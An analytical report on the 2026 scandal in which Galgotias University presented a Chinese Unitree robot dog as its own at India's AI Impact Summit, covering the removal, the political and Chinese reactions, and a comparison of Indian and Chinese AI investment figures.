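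The organisers included publicity in what they sold to exhibitors. Their academic brochure promised each exhibitor five special mentions in social media posts and three updates during the event. There is no evidence that the ministry's post was one of these, and the expo had its own accounts. But the organisers had committed to promoting exhibitors before knowing what they would show, which made it more necessary to check the exhibits in some way.

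On Wednesday Vaishnaw told reporters that if anyone had done wrong, "immediate action has been taken", and asked them to look at the other good AI solutions on display. Moneylife's *AI Expo*, which quotes him, reports that he had shared the clip himself before deleting it, but the remarks it quotes do not mention this.

### Wipro's TJ

Galgotias was not the only exhibitor with a renamed Go2. Wipro showed its own as "TJ", although Newslaundry found no TJ branding on it.

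Journalists were just as credulous. At least two private broadcasters and a news agency promoted the Chinese robot under an Indian exhibitor's name, without Singh's involvement. A PTI video caption said Wipro had showcased "its" dog robot, and the company's head of innovation, Varun Dubey, described the machine's abilities and possible industrial uses. The Hindi channel News18 India ran a headline calling TJ the hit of the summit, and NDTV broadcast a similar item. Newslaundry found no mention of the robot's origin in the News18 report.

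Wipro's representative did not say the company had built the robot. Newslaundry argues that the presentation still suggested an in-house innovation, and the new name encouraged that impression. But "its dog robot" can mean a robot Wipro owns, and an IT company can legitimately show what it does with a machine somebody else makes. Wipro's conduct therefore resembles the Galgotias press release more than the interview.

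Whether that difference justified removing only one of them depends on which official reason one accepts. Republic World's *'Do Not Display Items That Are Not Yours'* (2026) quotes Krishnan as saying on Wednesday, "Exhibitors must not display items that are not theirs." The Hitavada's *Galgotias asked to leave AI Summit after showing Chinese robot* (2026) reports much the same instruction. If "theirs" means made by the exhibitor, Wipro also broke the rule, as did anyone else who used a bought-in gadget to attract visitors. Galgotias had bought its robot, so it did not break the rule if "theirs" means owned by the exhibitor.

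In remarks quoted by Alt News, Krishnan also gave a different reason, which was that the government did not want controversy around the exhibits. "I'm not getting into whether they're right, or wrong," he said. This does distinguish the two cases, since the public anger was directed at Galgotias, but it is a poor principle because it makes the penalty depend on how many people noticed.

Five weeks later, Prasada, the junior IT minister, told Parliament in a written reply that Galgotias had been removed because it made "a misleading statement about a robotic product", Rediff reports. This is the best reason for treating the two exhibitors differently, and a fair one, because there is clear evidence that Galgotias made a false statement and none that Wipro did.

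Wipro does not appear to have faced any action. Newslaundry, which drew attention to TJ, mentions none, and Prasada named only Galgotias when explaining the removal. The organisers may have spoken to the company privately or asked it to label the robot, but neither they nor Wipro has said so.

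## The removal and the backlash

### The order to leave

Early on Wednesday 18 February, the morning after the interview, senior IT ministry officials told reporters that the university would have to leave the summit. An official quoted in ThePrint's *Galgotias University asked to vacate AI Summit pavilion after Chinese robodog row* (2026) said the ministry had taken up the issue itself. But according to Moneylife, staff at the stand said at first that nobody had formally told them to go and that they were still taking part. The stand stayed open for part of the day while they answered accusations of plagiarism.

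Both accounts could be true. The ministry may have told the university's management, or only the press, before anyone spoke to the people on the exhibition floor. News reports of the order are based on officials' statements, not a written notice, so it is hard to say when the order reached the university.

The stand then lost power, and a video by the news agency PTI shows university staff standing there with the lights off. NDTV says the power reportedly went off minutes after the order to leave, whereas ThePrint says it went off when the staff did not leave on their own. A security guard quoted in The Statesman's *Power disconnected at Galgotias University stall after China-made robodog row* said his supervisor had told him the stand was closing. He thought the lights "might have been switched off by the electricity department". He was guessing, but the outage was probably deliberate, since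 the ministry wanted the stand closed.

Officials put up barricades after the power cut, according to Nair's *India AI Summit* (2026), updated at 4 pm. ANI filmed the staff leaving. In its apology soon afterwards, the university said it had vacated the premises "understanding the organiser's sentiment", though it had been ordered to leave.

That evening Roy still could not find out whether the university had taken down its booth. The booth seems to have stayed up, because Shaastra reports that the "vast, empty kiosk" drew many visitors for the rest of the summit.

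The robot may have left the expo before the staff did. Singh told reporters on Wednesday that it had been there for two days and had gone back to the students' laboratory. If so, closing the stand mainly removed the university's other exhibits, including the students' apps. Singh said she regretted that the incident happened at an event meant to show students' work.

On Wednesday the university was still denying that it had made the claim. Asked about it before the official apology, Aishwarya Shrivastava, the professor who had defended the exhibit to ANI, told another news agency, IANS, "Not apology." She conceded only that the matter was "slightly misleading and misinterpreted". The university admitted that the claim was false only after it had lost its stand. If the organisers had let the students stay and asked for a public correction, they might not have got one that day.

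### What officials said about it

As the staff were leaving, Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, refused to judge who was right. But he told journalists that "misinformation cannot be encouraged" and that the government wanted exhibits to reflect "genuine, and actual work", Alt News reports. These statements are hard to reconcile, since calling a claim misinformation means judging it wrong.

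Krishnan's reluctance is easier to understand because the university had probably not yet apologised, and a ruling that it had lied would have started an argument about the meaning of "developed". He could close the stand without that argument by citing only the controversy.

He also tried to limit the ministry's responsibility. According to Asianet Newsable, he said that the summit was not a certification platform and that officials did not verify how every display had been developed, but relied on an implicit understanding that exhibitors would show only what they owned or had created. This accurately describes how the organisers let the space, but it doesn't explain why the ministry promoted the robot in a post that it later deleted.

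Krishnan warned against showing items that "are not theirs", but the headline of The Statesman's *Galgotias University robodog row fallout* presents this as an instruction to display "only original innovations", which is a much stricter rule. There is no public sign that officials enforced either version in the halls.

Abhishek Singh, a second official at the ministry, distinguished more carefully between the exhibit and how the university had presented it. In The Pioneer's *Robot dog claim at AI summit triggers storm*, he says the intention was not to stifle innovation, but that exhibits should not mislead. By that standard, a university could show a Chinese robot as long as it said who made it.

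Vaishnaw spoke only conditionally about "wrongdoing" that day, and in the words Moneylife quotes he did not name the university or say what it had done. Moneylife nevertheless presented his remarks as confirmation of wrongdoing.

The government explained the removal most clearly in Prasada's written reply to Parliament in March, which attributed it to a misleading statement. By then the government could say this safely, because the university had admitted giving incorrect information. But Prasada attributed the statement to the university rather than to the unauthorised employee the university had blamed. The reply, as Rediff reports it, does not mention the ministry's own post about the robot.

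### The opposition and the ruling party

Opposition politicians mostly blamed the government. Congress, the largest opposition party, said Modi had made India a laughing stock in AI and complained that Chinese media were mocking the country. Its leader in the lower house, Rahul Gandhi, called the summit a "disorganised PR spectacle". According to Asianet Newsable (2026), party spokesman Pawan Khera said AI in India stood for "Ashwini is Incompetent" and accused the ruling party of reducing the event to a "cheap China Bazaar". Another Congress politician, Gurdeep Singh Sappal, compared the summit to a school science exhibition.

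Mahua Moitra, an MP from the Trinamool Congress, a separate party based in West Bengal, wrote to the minister, Vaishnaw, that deleting posts did not change reality and that he should resign. She suggested he join Galgotias as "Professor of Spin". Vaishnaw did not resign, and on Friday he presented the summit's results at the closing press conference.

Moitra's criticism was the best supported, because Vaishnaw had shared pictures of a robot dog and then deleted the post. Khera's "China Bazaar" was an exaggeration, since journalists had identified only two renamed Chinese robots at the expo.

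The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which leads the national government, responded by attacking Congress. Its spokesman Gaurav Bhatia said on Wednesday that people without intelligence should not post "ready-made tweets" about artificial intelligence. Outlook India's *BJP Hits Back at Rahul Gandhi Over AI Summit Remarks* reports that he also accused Gandhi of trying to tarnish the country's image whenever other countries praise it, and alleged that Congress plots to do this at its headquarters.

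On Thursday a second spokesman, Pradeep Bhandari, said Congress was making an "illicit generalisation" from one incident. He pointed to the size of the crowds and to the heads of AI companies who had come to Delhi. He was right that one stand is little evidence about the other exhibitors, but he did not address the complaint about the ministry's post. According to Asianet Newsable, he also said that only people who were against India could think as Congress did.

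### The university's political links

John Brittas, an MP from the Communist Party of India (Marxist), wrote that Galgotias had enjoyed the "patronage and support" of prominent BJP leaders. He named the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, and the BJP politician Sambit Patra as guests at its events, and presented the robot as a result of these ties.

The university's links to BJP politicians are well documented. ThePrint's *‘Urban Maxwell’, ministers’ blessings & a Chinese robot meme fest* (2026) reports that Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, was chief guest at the university's graduation ceremony in May 2025, where the deputy chief minister of Uttar Pradesh and a BJP member of Parliament joined him. Goyal opened an AI teaching laboratory the same day and praised the university's patent filings. In December 2025, two months before the summit, Yogi Adityanath, the BJP chief minister of Uttar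 Pradesh, visited the campus and called the university a "model for other institutions". In early 2014, when Modi was still chief minister of Gujarat, he presented the university's chancellor with an award for academics and global links.

Prateek Goyal's 2026 investigation for Newslaundry, *The making of Galgotias*, adds that the chancellor and his son Dhruv, the chief executive, were guests at Modi's swearing-in. The university has also taken part in events connected with the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP grew. In November 2024 the head of the RSS visited the university's pavilion at an exhibition run by an RSS affiliate, and Galgotias publicised a "Best Exhibitor" award from the event.

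The university was open about all of this, and much of Prateek Goyal's evidence comes from its own press releases and social media. Even during the row, Shrivastava told IANS that "our university aligns with the Prime Minister's vision and mission". In 2024 a group of the university's students marched against Congress over the party's supposed plans to redistribute wealth. They were mocked across the country after a television reporter found that they could not explain the protest.

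This shows that the university courted the ruling party and that the party's politicians were happy to appear on campus, but the evidence of patronage is thin. Ministers open buildings and hand out degrees at many private universities, and nothing published shows that a politician helped Galgotias get its stand or told the ministry to share the video.

Some evidence also suggests that the university did not simply receive favours. The Yamuna Expressway Industrial Development Authority, a state body that had allotted land for the campus, tried to recover about Rs 12 crore from the university's parent society towards extra compensation for farmers. The society persuaded the High Court to quash the demand in 2020, but the authority petitioned the Supreme Court and won in 2022, when the BJP was governing the state. The dispute continues. A well-protected institution might have expected the authority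 to drop the matter.

The links may have made officials less likely to doubt the university's claims in February, especially any who had seen the chief minister praise Galgotias in December. This is speculation, but it would fit what happened better than an intervention by someone senior. Bhatia and Bhandari did not address the links in their reported remarks, and the university did not answer questions from Newslaundry or ThePrint before they published.

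### The treatment of Neha Singh

When the university blamed its "ill-informed" representative, many people who had mocked Singh began to defend her. The Week's *What is Prof Neha Singh's qualification?* collected posts on X accusing the university of scapegoating her. One user said the university had given her the script and then thrown her "under the bus". Another argued that the leadership makes such decisions, not one person.

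There is no evidence that the sentence that caused the trouble was scripted. But the critics were right that the leadership had a part in it, since the university's press release had renamed the robot and left out its maker. The university had also displayed a bought robot at an education fair in 2025. That robot was Temi, an assistant made by an American company, and ThePrint reports that the university did not publicly claim to have developed it. This suggests that the university liked to attract visitors with other companies' robots but did not habitually claim them as its own.

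The Week reports that Singh has headed a communication department since November 2023 and has degrees in business and commerce. She was senior enough for a reporter to reasonably take her word, but had no obvious training that would have helped her recognise the robot.

Reports conflict on Singh's employment status. The Week says the university sent her on leave, barred her from campus until an inquiry finished, and issued a show-cause notice, a formal demand that an employee explain her conduct. It cites the registrar, Nitin Kumar Gaur, speaking to the broadcaster TV9, as the source for the leave and the notice. But on Thursday 19 February, Gaur told ANI: "She is not suspended and has been told to stay." NDTV (2026) published this quote on Friday and noted that Singh's LinkedIn profile apparently showed her as open to work.

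The two accounts are compatible if Gaur did not count leave during an inquiry as a suspension, and if "told to stay" meant that she would keep her post rather than keep coming to work. His statement to ANI is the better evidence because he made it on camera, whereas The Week was repeating another outlet's report. Either way, she was still an employee at the end of that week.

Gaur also told ANI that the university was investigating why the mistake had happened. But he had already decided who was at fault, since he said in the same interview that people should not question the whole university "because of one person's wrongdoing". A useful inquiry would also have covered who chose the name Orion, who wrote and approved the press release, and what the staff at the stand knew about the robot.

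The university does not appear to have published any findings. The most recent evidence of Singh's position is a 31 March report in The Siasat Daily about a message that students were sharing online. The message concerned attendance at a public event, and the newspaper attributed it to Neha Singh, "head of the communication department at Galgotias University". If the message was genuine and recent, she had either returned to work within six weeks of the summit or never left.

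### Reactions in China

The story reached China during the Spring Festival holiday. The state-run newspaper Global Times promoted it on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, under a hashtag about an Indian university that had bought a Unitree robot dog and presented it as developed in-house. According to StratNews Global, an Indian outlet, the hashtag passed nine million views in two hours and topped the trending list. Congress was right that a Chinese state outlet had helped spread the joke.

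In a popular comment, one user welcomed the "laughing news" on the second day of the new year. Other users took the episode as proof that China led the world in technology, and some said it had overtaken American robot makers such as Boston Dynamics. StratNews Global objected that China still depends on Dutch machines to make the most advanced chips and on Western engines for its airliners. This is a fair objection to the claim about technology in general, but it has little bearing on whether China makes better robot dogs.

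Some Chinese coverage reported the incident without mockery. *University removed from AI summit after presenting Chinese robot as own* (CGTN, 2026), a short, neutral item from the state broadcaster's English-language service, said that Singh "appeared to claim" the robot and included the university's denial of any intent to mislead. *印度一大学深陷“机器狗造假”风波,被勒令撤出国家AI峰会* (2026), a Weibo post by the user 美国创业者 ("American entrepreneur"), relayed a Reuters report in Chinese but mistranslated Singh as crediting the robot to the University of Calcutta, an uninvolved public university more than a thousand kilometres away.

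Chinese commentary on the summit as a whole was more serious. Sana Hashmi, a fellow at the Taiwan Asia Exchange Foundation, surveyed it in ThePrint's *How China sees Delhi AI Summit* (2026). The writers generally saw the event as a bid for visibility and did not regard India as a rival on China's level. Some thought India could become a third pole beside the United States and China if it used its engineers, data and low costs. A correspondent for Guangming Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, noted that AI investment was pouring into India but that the country was short of specialised talent and chip-making capacity. According to one commentary, the disorder of the first day could weaken India's claims to technological competence.

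Hashmi does not mention the robot dog. Her sources are more often journalists and bloggers than researchers, and a different selection might have mentioned it. Still, her sources doubted India's computing power, data and research, and would have done so even if Galgotias had not attended the summit.

The Chinese government seems to have ignored the incident in public. Its vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, addressed the summit on 19 February, the day after the removal. I-AIIG (2026), an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that he presented Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and described China's achievements in AI. His speech shows that Shaastra was wrong to say that China had sent no delegation because of the holiday.

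### The other exhibitors

The affair took attention away from exhibitors who had done nothing wrong. Alt News wrote that by Wednesday afternoon it had overshadowed everything else at the summit, including the foreign leaders. Abhishek Singh asked that it not overshadow the effort "that the others have put in".

The incident also made visitors suspicious of other exhibitors. At the pavilion of Bihar, a state in eastern India, the Patna-based startup NeoGenTech was showing a humanoid robot. Shaastra reports that the startup's representatives had to keep telling visitors they were "not pulling a Galgotias". The robot could move its face and hands and speak several languages, including Mandarin, but its legs were unfinished.

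NeoGenTech's trouble shows that a false claim of this kind can harm other exhibitors, especially small startups. A large company can survive some doubt about a robot on its stand, but a startup whose main attraction is a robot it built itself loses much of its appeal if visitors assume the robot was bought from a Chinese supplier. The unfinished legs may have helped NeoGenTech's case, since a company buying a humanoid for display would presumably choose one that could walk.

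### The university after the summit

On Thursday 19 February, the morning after it apologised, Galgotias ran a half-page advertisement in the Economic Times about its Rs 350 crore AI investment. Newspapers sell such space in advance, so the university may have booked the advertisement before the row, but it evidently did not withdraw it.

On the same day, the matter reached the legislature of Uttar Pradesh, the university's home state. Members of the opposition Samajwadi Party demanded an inquiry with a deadline. One of them, Pankaj Malik, said the state should cancel the university's recognition if it was at fault. The Speaker refused a formal discussion because the central government had organised the summit, in Delhi, but the chair later let members talk about the matter (Ahmed, 2026, *Samajwadi Party calls Galgotias University’s robot dog display ‘mockery of UP’*).

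The Speaker's reason applies to the expo but not to the university, which exists under an Act the same legislature passed in 2011. The state could therefore have investigated the university's conduct wherever the expo was held. But cancelling its recognition would have punished thousands of students for a false statement the university had already withdrawn. No regulator is publicly known to have opened a case or imposed a penalty, so losing the stand seems to have been the only official sanction.

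The university was soon in the news again over its relations with the government. On 28 March, Modi opened the first phase of Noida International Airport, not far from the campus. Oneindia's *Attend The Event To Get Attendance!* describes online videos in which students said the university had told them to arrive early in the morning and board buses to the event. The message attributed to Singh was about this event. One student told the Hindustan Times that a faculty member had required them to take part and that the university credited them with two days of attendance. Another claimed that more than 300 buses had come from Galgotias alone, a figure nobody has confirmed.

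Two other institutions in the area confirmed that they, like Galgotias, had taken students to the ceremony. One of them, JSS Academy of Technical Education, also promised students two days of attendance credit and a certificate. Manoj Jha, an opposition member of the upper house, nevertheless brought up the robot, saying he had heard that organisers wanted students to come with teachers "who gained recognition during the recent AI summit".

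In other respects the university soon returned to normal. In late April its students presented ideas for monitoring farms and detecting crop disease at a youth event run by NDTV, one of the outlets that had covered the scandal most closely. But Galgotias was still associated with the scandal in October, when it scored above the Indian Institute of Science, one of the country's foremost research institutions, on a measure of research quality. Hindustan Times' *Galgotias outscores IISc on THE’s ‘research quality’ metric, raising questions* (2026) mentioned the robot dog in the summary under its headline.

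In November the university hosted the National Robotics Championship, a two-day robot and drone contest for student teams from across India. A former director general at the government's defence research organisation opened it. Odisha Diary and India Education Diary carried the announcement under the same headline, *India Needs Engineers Who Build Advanced Systems, Not Just Use Them* (both 2026), just as several news sites had carried the release about ORION. The headline is a remark by Dhruv Galgotia, the chief executive. The university had made much the same point in February, when its first statement about the robot said it was building "minds that will soon design, engineer and manufacture such technologies".

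## The gap with China in AI investment

Several commentators took the renamed robot as a sign that India spends too little on AI. The harshest criticism came from Sinha's *India's AI Carnival* (2026), an essay in the weekly newspaper of the Communist Party of India (Marxist). It called Galgotias "an almost perfect symbol" of a national strategy that puts publicity before productive capacity, and argued that China is ahead because of state direction and long-term capital, not talent. Invezz's *The Robodog that exposed India's AI education crisis* (2026) quoted Naveen Garg, head of computer science at IIT Delhi, who said that China and the United States had put huge resources into creating good researchers and that India had not. A fellow of the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, mentioned the robot in an article for The Wire (2026) about India's shortage of processors and data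 centres.

Their argument is strongest when it does not depend on anyone's honesty. Buying a robot takes a budget and a supplier, whereas developing one takes laboratories, engineers, testing and years of funding before there is anything to show. Without that funding, institutions buy finished products and present as much as they can as their own. China funded this development and now sells robot dogs around the world. Two exhibitors at India's national showcase ended up with the same Chinese machine because India had not made that investment.

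This argument holds only if the gap in investment is large and explains the exhibit. The size of the gap varies widely depending on whether one counts venture capital, company spending on computing, public programmes or pledges.

### Venture capital

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks how much of it goes to AI companies. Its *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* gives $194 billion for the United States and $13.9 billion for China. *Mind the Capital gap* (Institute for Competitiveness, 2026), by Amit Kapoor and Sheen Zutshi, gives about $2.5 billion for India, using the same database. By these figures, Chinese companies raised between five and six times as much as Indian ones, and American companies raised 14 times as much as Chinese ones.

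Other counts for India range from a quarter of the OECD figure to more than one and a half times that figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the highest, $4.1 billion. Angel One's *India’s Share of Global AI Funding Stands at 0.6% in 2025* (2026) cites $1.34 billion from the research company CB Insights. The lowest, $643 million, comes from the startup database Tracxn.

| AI funding in 2025, $ billion | United States | China | India | China as a multiple of India |
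|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD database, venture capital | 194 | 13.9 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Stanford HAI, all private investment | 285.9 | 12.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The totals differ mainly because the sources define an AI company differently. The OECD uses a data provider's categories and adds companies whose descriptions contain certain keywords. A lender or delivery service that advertises its use of AI can therefore have all its funding counted under one method and none under another. Tracxn's low total probably reflects a narrower definition. Stanford HAI includes private equity as well as venture capital, which raises its total. The totals also depend on when they were compiled, since databases often add small deals months after they happen.

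Taking each country's total from a different source can distort the gap. Dividing the OECD's total for China by Tracxn's total for India, for example, gives a ratio of more than 21 to one.

China's economy is between four and five times the size of India's, so AI investment three to six times India's is roughly in proportion. The two countries are closer in the number of newly funded AI companies, with Stanford HAI counting 161 in China and 108 in India in 2025. The investment gap is wider over the period since 2013, in which China has attracted $131.8 billion of private AI investment and India $15.4 billion.

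The trend is worse for India than the 2025 ratio suggests. Global venture capital investment in AI fell by half after 2021 and had recovered fully by 2025, but according to Kapoor and Zutshi, India's fell from $5.7 billion to $2.5 billion over those four years. They blame domestic investors who prefer safe, short-term businesses. Hu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025* that Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026. That figure comes from a Chinese database with its own definitions, so it cannot be compared with the OECD's. But it exceeds the database's total for all of 2025, so the gap with India has probably widened this year.

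### What companies spend on computing

Venture capital figures exclude spending by governments and established companies, which pay for much of the AI work in China. ByteDance, which created TikTok, had capital spending of 150 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stocktwits' *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals* (2025). Not all of that went to AI, but it is 50% more than all the venture capital the OECD found for Chinese AI companies. The online retailer Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before, mostly in cloud computing and data centres, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2026).

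Sinha states that China "poured over $125 billion" into AI infrastructure in 2025 but gives no source. The traceable forecasts are lower. Bank of America expected Chinese capital spending on AI of 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) that year, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. DW's *China's AI ambitions target US tech dominance* (2025) gives a projection of nearly $100 billion for the state and private sector together.

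The $125 billion may come from adding two forecasts. Researchers at Renmin University expected large technology and telecoms companies to invest 490 billion yuan, as China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* reports. Bank of America's forecast included up to 400 billion yuan from the government, according to Tech Wire Asia. The sum is 890 billion yuan, or almost exactly $125 billion at the exchange rate of the time. This is a guess, but if it is right, the figure adds the top of Bank of America's range to an estimate that used different definitions.

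The market research company IDC (2026) counted only AI hardware, nearly all of it servers, and put China's purchases at $8.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about $34 billion a year at that rate. This figure leaves out buildings, power supply and much else, so it does not refute the larger forecasts. China most likely spent somewhat under $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, though this estimate rests on forecasts rather than financial accounts.

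Even so, China is far behind the United States in AI investment. Goldman Sachs expected the leading Chinese internet companies to invest more than $70 billion in 2026, 15–20% of what it expected from their American counterparts.

There is no comparable total for Indian companies, but the capacity of their data centres gives some idea. The Wire, citing The Economist, puts India's capacity at 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, against 9.5 in China and 38.7 in the United States. China has about seven times as much as India, a wider gap than in venture capital. These figures cover all data centres, many of which do little AI work. India's capacity has tripled since 2020.

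### The IndiaAI Mission

The two countries differ most in public money. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (about $1.15 billion) over five years, but the government has spent it slowly. It set aside Rs 552 crore for 2024–25 and then cut this to Rs 173 crore, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. Actual spending that year was Rs 19.24 crore, according to *India AI Mission* (2026) by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. The government cut the 2025–26 budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore and budgeted Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27. Telecom Live's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay* (2026) reports that officials described the lower outlay as part of a deliberate strategy.

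ThePrint's *Budget 2026 allocates Rs 1,000 crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2026) puts the money used in 2025–26 at around Rs 800 crore, a government estimate made before the year ended. According to a ministry reply to Parliament on 13 February, summarised on the personal website veda.ng, the body that runs the mission had received Rs 400.94 crore in total by 9 February, a week before the summit. That is 3.9% of the five-year budget, which the cabinet had approved almost two years earlier.

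The Takshashila Institution says more than Rs 1,100 crore of computing subsidies had been "disbursed", nearly three times what the mission had received. It was probably counting subsidies the government had approved but not yet paid.

The mission's best-known achievement is its pool of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. In March, Prasada, the junior IT minister, told Parliament that the pool had more than 38,000 GPUs, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). Vaishnaw had said at the summit that another 20,000 would follow within weeks.

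Private companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, buy and run these processors, and the mission pays part of the bill for approved users. Officials call a processor "onboarded" when a company has committed it to the scheme, which may be well before anyone can use it. In mid-2025, companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 the government had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

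Many of the processors also seem to be idle. According to veda.ng, the Economic Times reported that the companies had committed 33,099, the mission had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of the total. In October a senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government planned to let the companies sell their spare capacity abroad. It was also holding a bidding round for 10,000 more processors, for which it would buy five years of computing time in advance. It is unclear how many of the 20,000 that Vaishnaw promised had arrived by then.

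Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both reports can be right if the idle processors are the wrong type, or if the companies that need them do not qualify for the scheme or find it too slow. Takshashila Institution had warned in 2025 that the eligibility rules would leave capacity unused.

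The official figures for computing time do not settle this because they probably leave out the model developers, who received over 85% of the computing subsidy according to Takshashila Institution. In August, ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gave a total of 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU hours for 237 projects, enough to run 38,000 processors for ten days. But one developer, Sarvam, reportedly received 4,096 processors for six months, or almost 18 million hours.

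The government's support for Sarvam is also smaller than the Rs 246.72 crore its press office announced, which is the full price of the computing. According to veda.ng, the subsidy is reportedly Rs 98.68 crore, about 40% of the price, provided as debt that the state can convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* links the conversion to a $300 million funding round, which is more than twice the IndiaAI Mission's budget for the year.

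China's government spends far more on AI than India's. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that state-run investment funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or about $8 billion a year. Bank of America forecast that the government would spend up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion) on AI in 2025. Even a tenth of that would exceed the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget.

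As the summit opened, the Indian government also allocated $1.1 billion for startups in AI and other advanced technologies, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Adding all of it would roughly double the Indian figure but leave the comparison with China much the same.

The commentators are right that India's public spending on AI is tiny compared with China's. But a larger budget alone would not have helped much, since the mission has spent only a small part of its existing budget.

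### The summit's pledges

In March, Prasada told Parliament that companies had made investment commitments of more than $250 billion at the summit, according to Rediff. Most of this came from two Indian conglomerates, Reliance Industries, which pledged about $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Group, which pledged $100 billion over a decade, both mainly for data centres. In another reply, covered in The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Prasada said large Indian companies had announced plans worth over $100 billion. This is consistent with the two pledges but oddly low, since they total about $210 billion, and the minister may have been counting differently.

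The Reliance and Adani pledges average about $26 billion a year. If both companies keep them, together they will spend a little more each year than ByteDance alone spent in 2025. That would still be a large increase for India, more than ten times what investors put into its AI startups in 2025.

American companies have also promised money. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* lists $15 billion from Google over five years, $17.5 billion from Microsoft over four, and $35 billion from Amazon by 2030. Microsoft and Amazon announced their pledges in December 2025, two months before the summit, and Amazon's also covers its logistics business. Adding these pledges to the $250 billion may count some money twice and include some that has little to do with AI.

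Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published a tally of what they had spent or built by late 2026. Most of the news since the summit has been about further plans. Yotta, for example, wants to install 95,000 Nvidia processors in Delhi for $7.5 billion, according to the trade site Compute Forecast (*Yotta's $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India's AI Race*, 2026). In July, Vaishnaw was still promising that India would add computing capacity (Times of Oman, *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*, 2026). Ten months is too soon to expect a ten-year building programme to be far along, but for now the $250 billion is a statement of intentions and is not comparable to money that Chinese companies have already spent.

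In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China planned to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on data centres that would use at least 80% Chinese chips. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) called the sum "peanuts" and pointed out that officials had given the same number in January 2025.

China's requirement for domestic chips points to a difference in control that the investment totals don't show. Reliance and Adani will own the buildings and much of the power supply in India, but the most advanced processors will come from American companies. Some of the tenants will also be American. Rai reports that Tata Consultancy Services will start with 100 megawatts of capacity in a partnership with OpenAI and could expand to a gigawatt. He also notes that the government has given foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers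 worldwide from Indian data centres.

Sinha therefore calls the building programme "the Indian landing pad for American AI". This overstates the case, because Indian developers will be able to rent the same machines, and Reliance describes its own plan as sovereign infrastructure. But owning a data centre gives India little control over the models that run in it, and Indian developers are not currently using all the processors reserved for them.

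### Whether India has to match China

Some of the money in these figures goes further in India, but this helps India more in a comparison with the United States than in one with China. Engineers' salaries are lower in India, and Sarvam's computing bill of about $27 million suggests that an Indian company can train a fairly large model without billions of dollars. However, Nvidia's chips are no cheaper for Indian companies. China also has lower wages than the United States, and its developer DeepSeek became famous for training good models cheaply.

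Another reply is that India has chosen to use AI widely and leave frontier models, the most capable ones available, to others. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (2026) observed that the finance minister emphasised farming, schools and public services in the February budget speech and announced no large investment in frontier models. This is a sensible choice for a country with India's income. It also makes comparing total spending less relevant, because a hospital that uses AI to read scans gains nothing from its country having trained the largest model.

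But investment and subsidies do not match this strategy very closely. The OECD's investment count has more than halved since 2021, even though it includes companies that build applications, which one would expect investors to back if India were concentrating on them. The mission's computing subsidy has gone mostly to developers of Indian models. The Takshashila Institution partly defends this on the grounds that the models are meant to let citizens use public services in their own languages.

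Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the mission spends too much on computing, which takes over 40% of its budget, and too little on good data in India's many languages. He says chip companies are making computing cheaper anyway, but nobody else will pay to collect the data. The idle processors support his argument. The shortage of chips and memory in October somewhat weakens it, because it shows that computing does not become easier to get every year.

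India can also use models that other countries have paid to develop. Chinese companies let anyone download models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, so an Indian startup can build on them without paying to train its own. It can keep a downloaded model even if relations between the two countries get worse, which addresses part of the government's worry about renting foreign systems. It would still need processors to run the model, and it could not count on the developer releasing the next version. This is the best of the three replies for software companies, but it doesn't help companies that want to make robots.

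### Whether the robot is evidence

Galgotias reportedly paid Rs 2.5 lakh for its Go2, and the IndiaAI Mission's budget would buy more than 400,000 of them at that price. The purchase is too small to judge India's investment in AI by, and it became notorious because the robot was falsely presented as Indian-made, not because of what it cost.

Invezz argues more carefully that scarcity pushes institutions to chase appearances, including by renaming imported machines. That may be true of many Indian colleges, but Galgotias is a poor example. Its parent society held Rs 216 crore in cash a year before the summit, and Sinha himself points out that the university received a research grant of Rs 42 lakh from a technology hub at IIT Bombay only weeks before the event. Scarcity also doesn't explain why Wipro, one of India's largest IT companies, renamed the same model.

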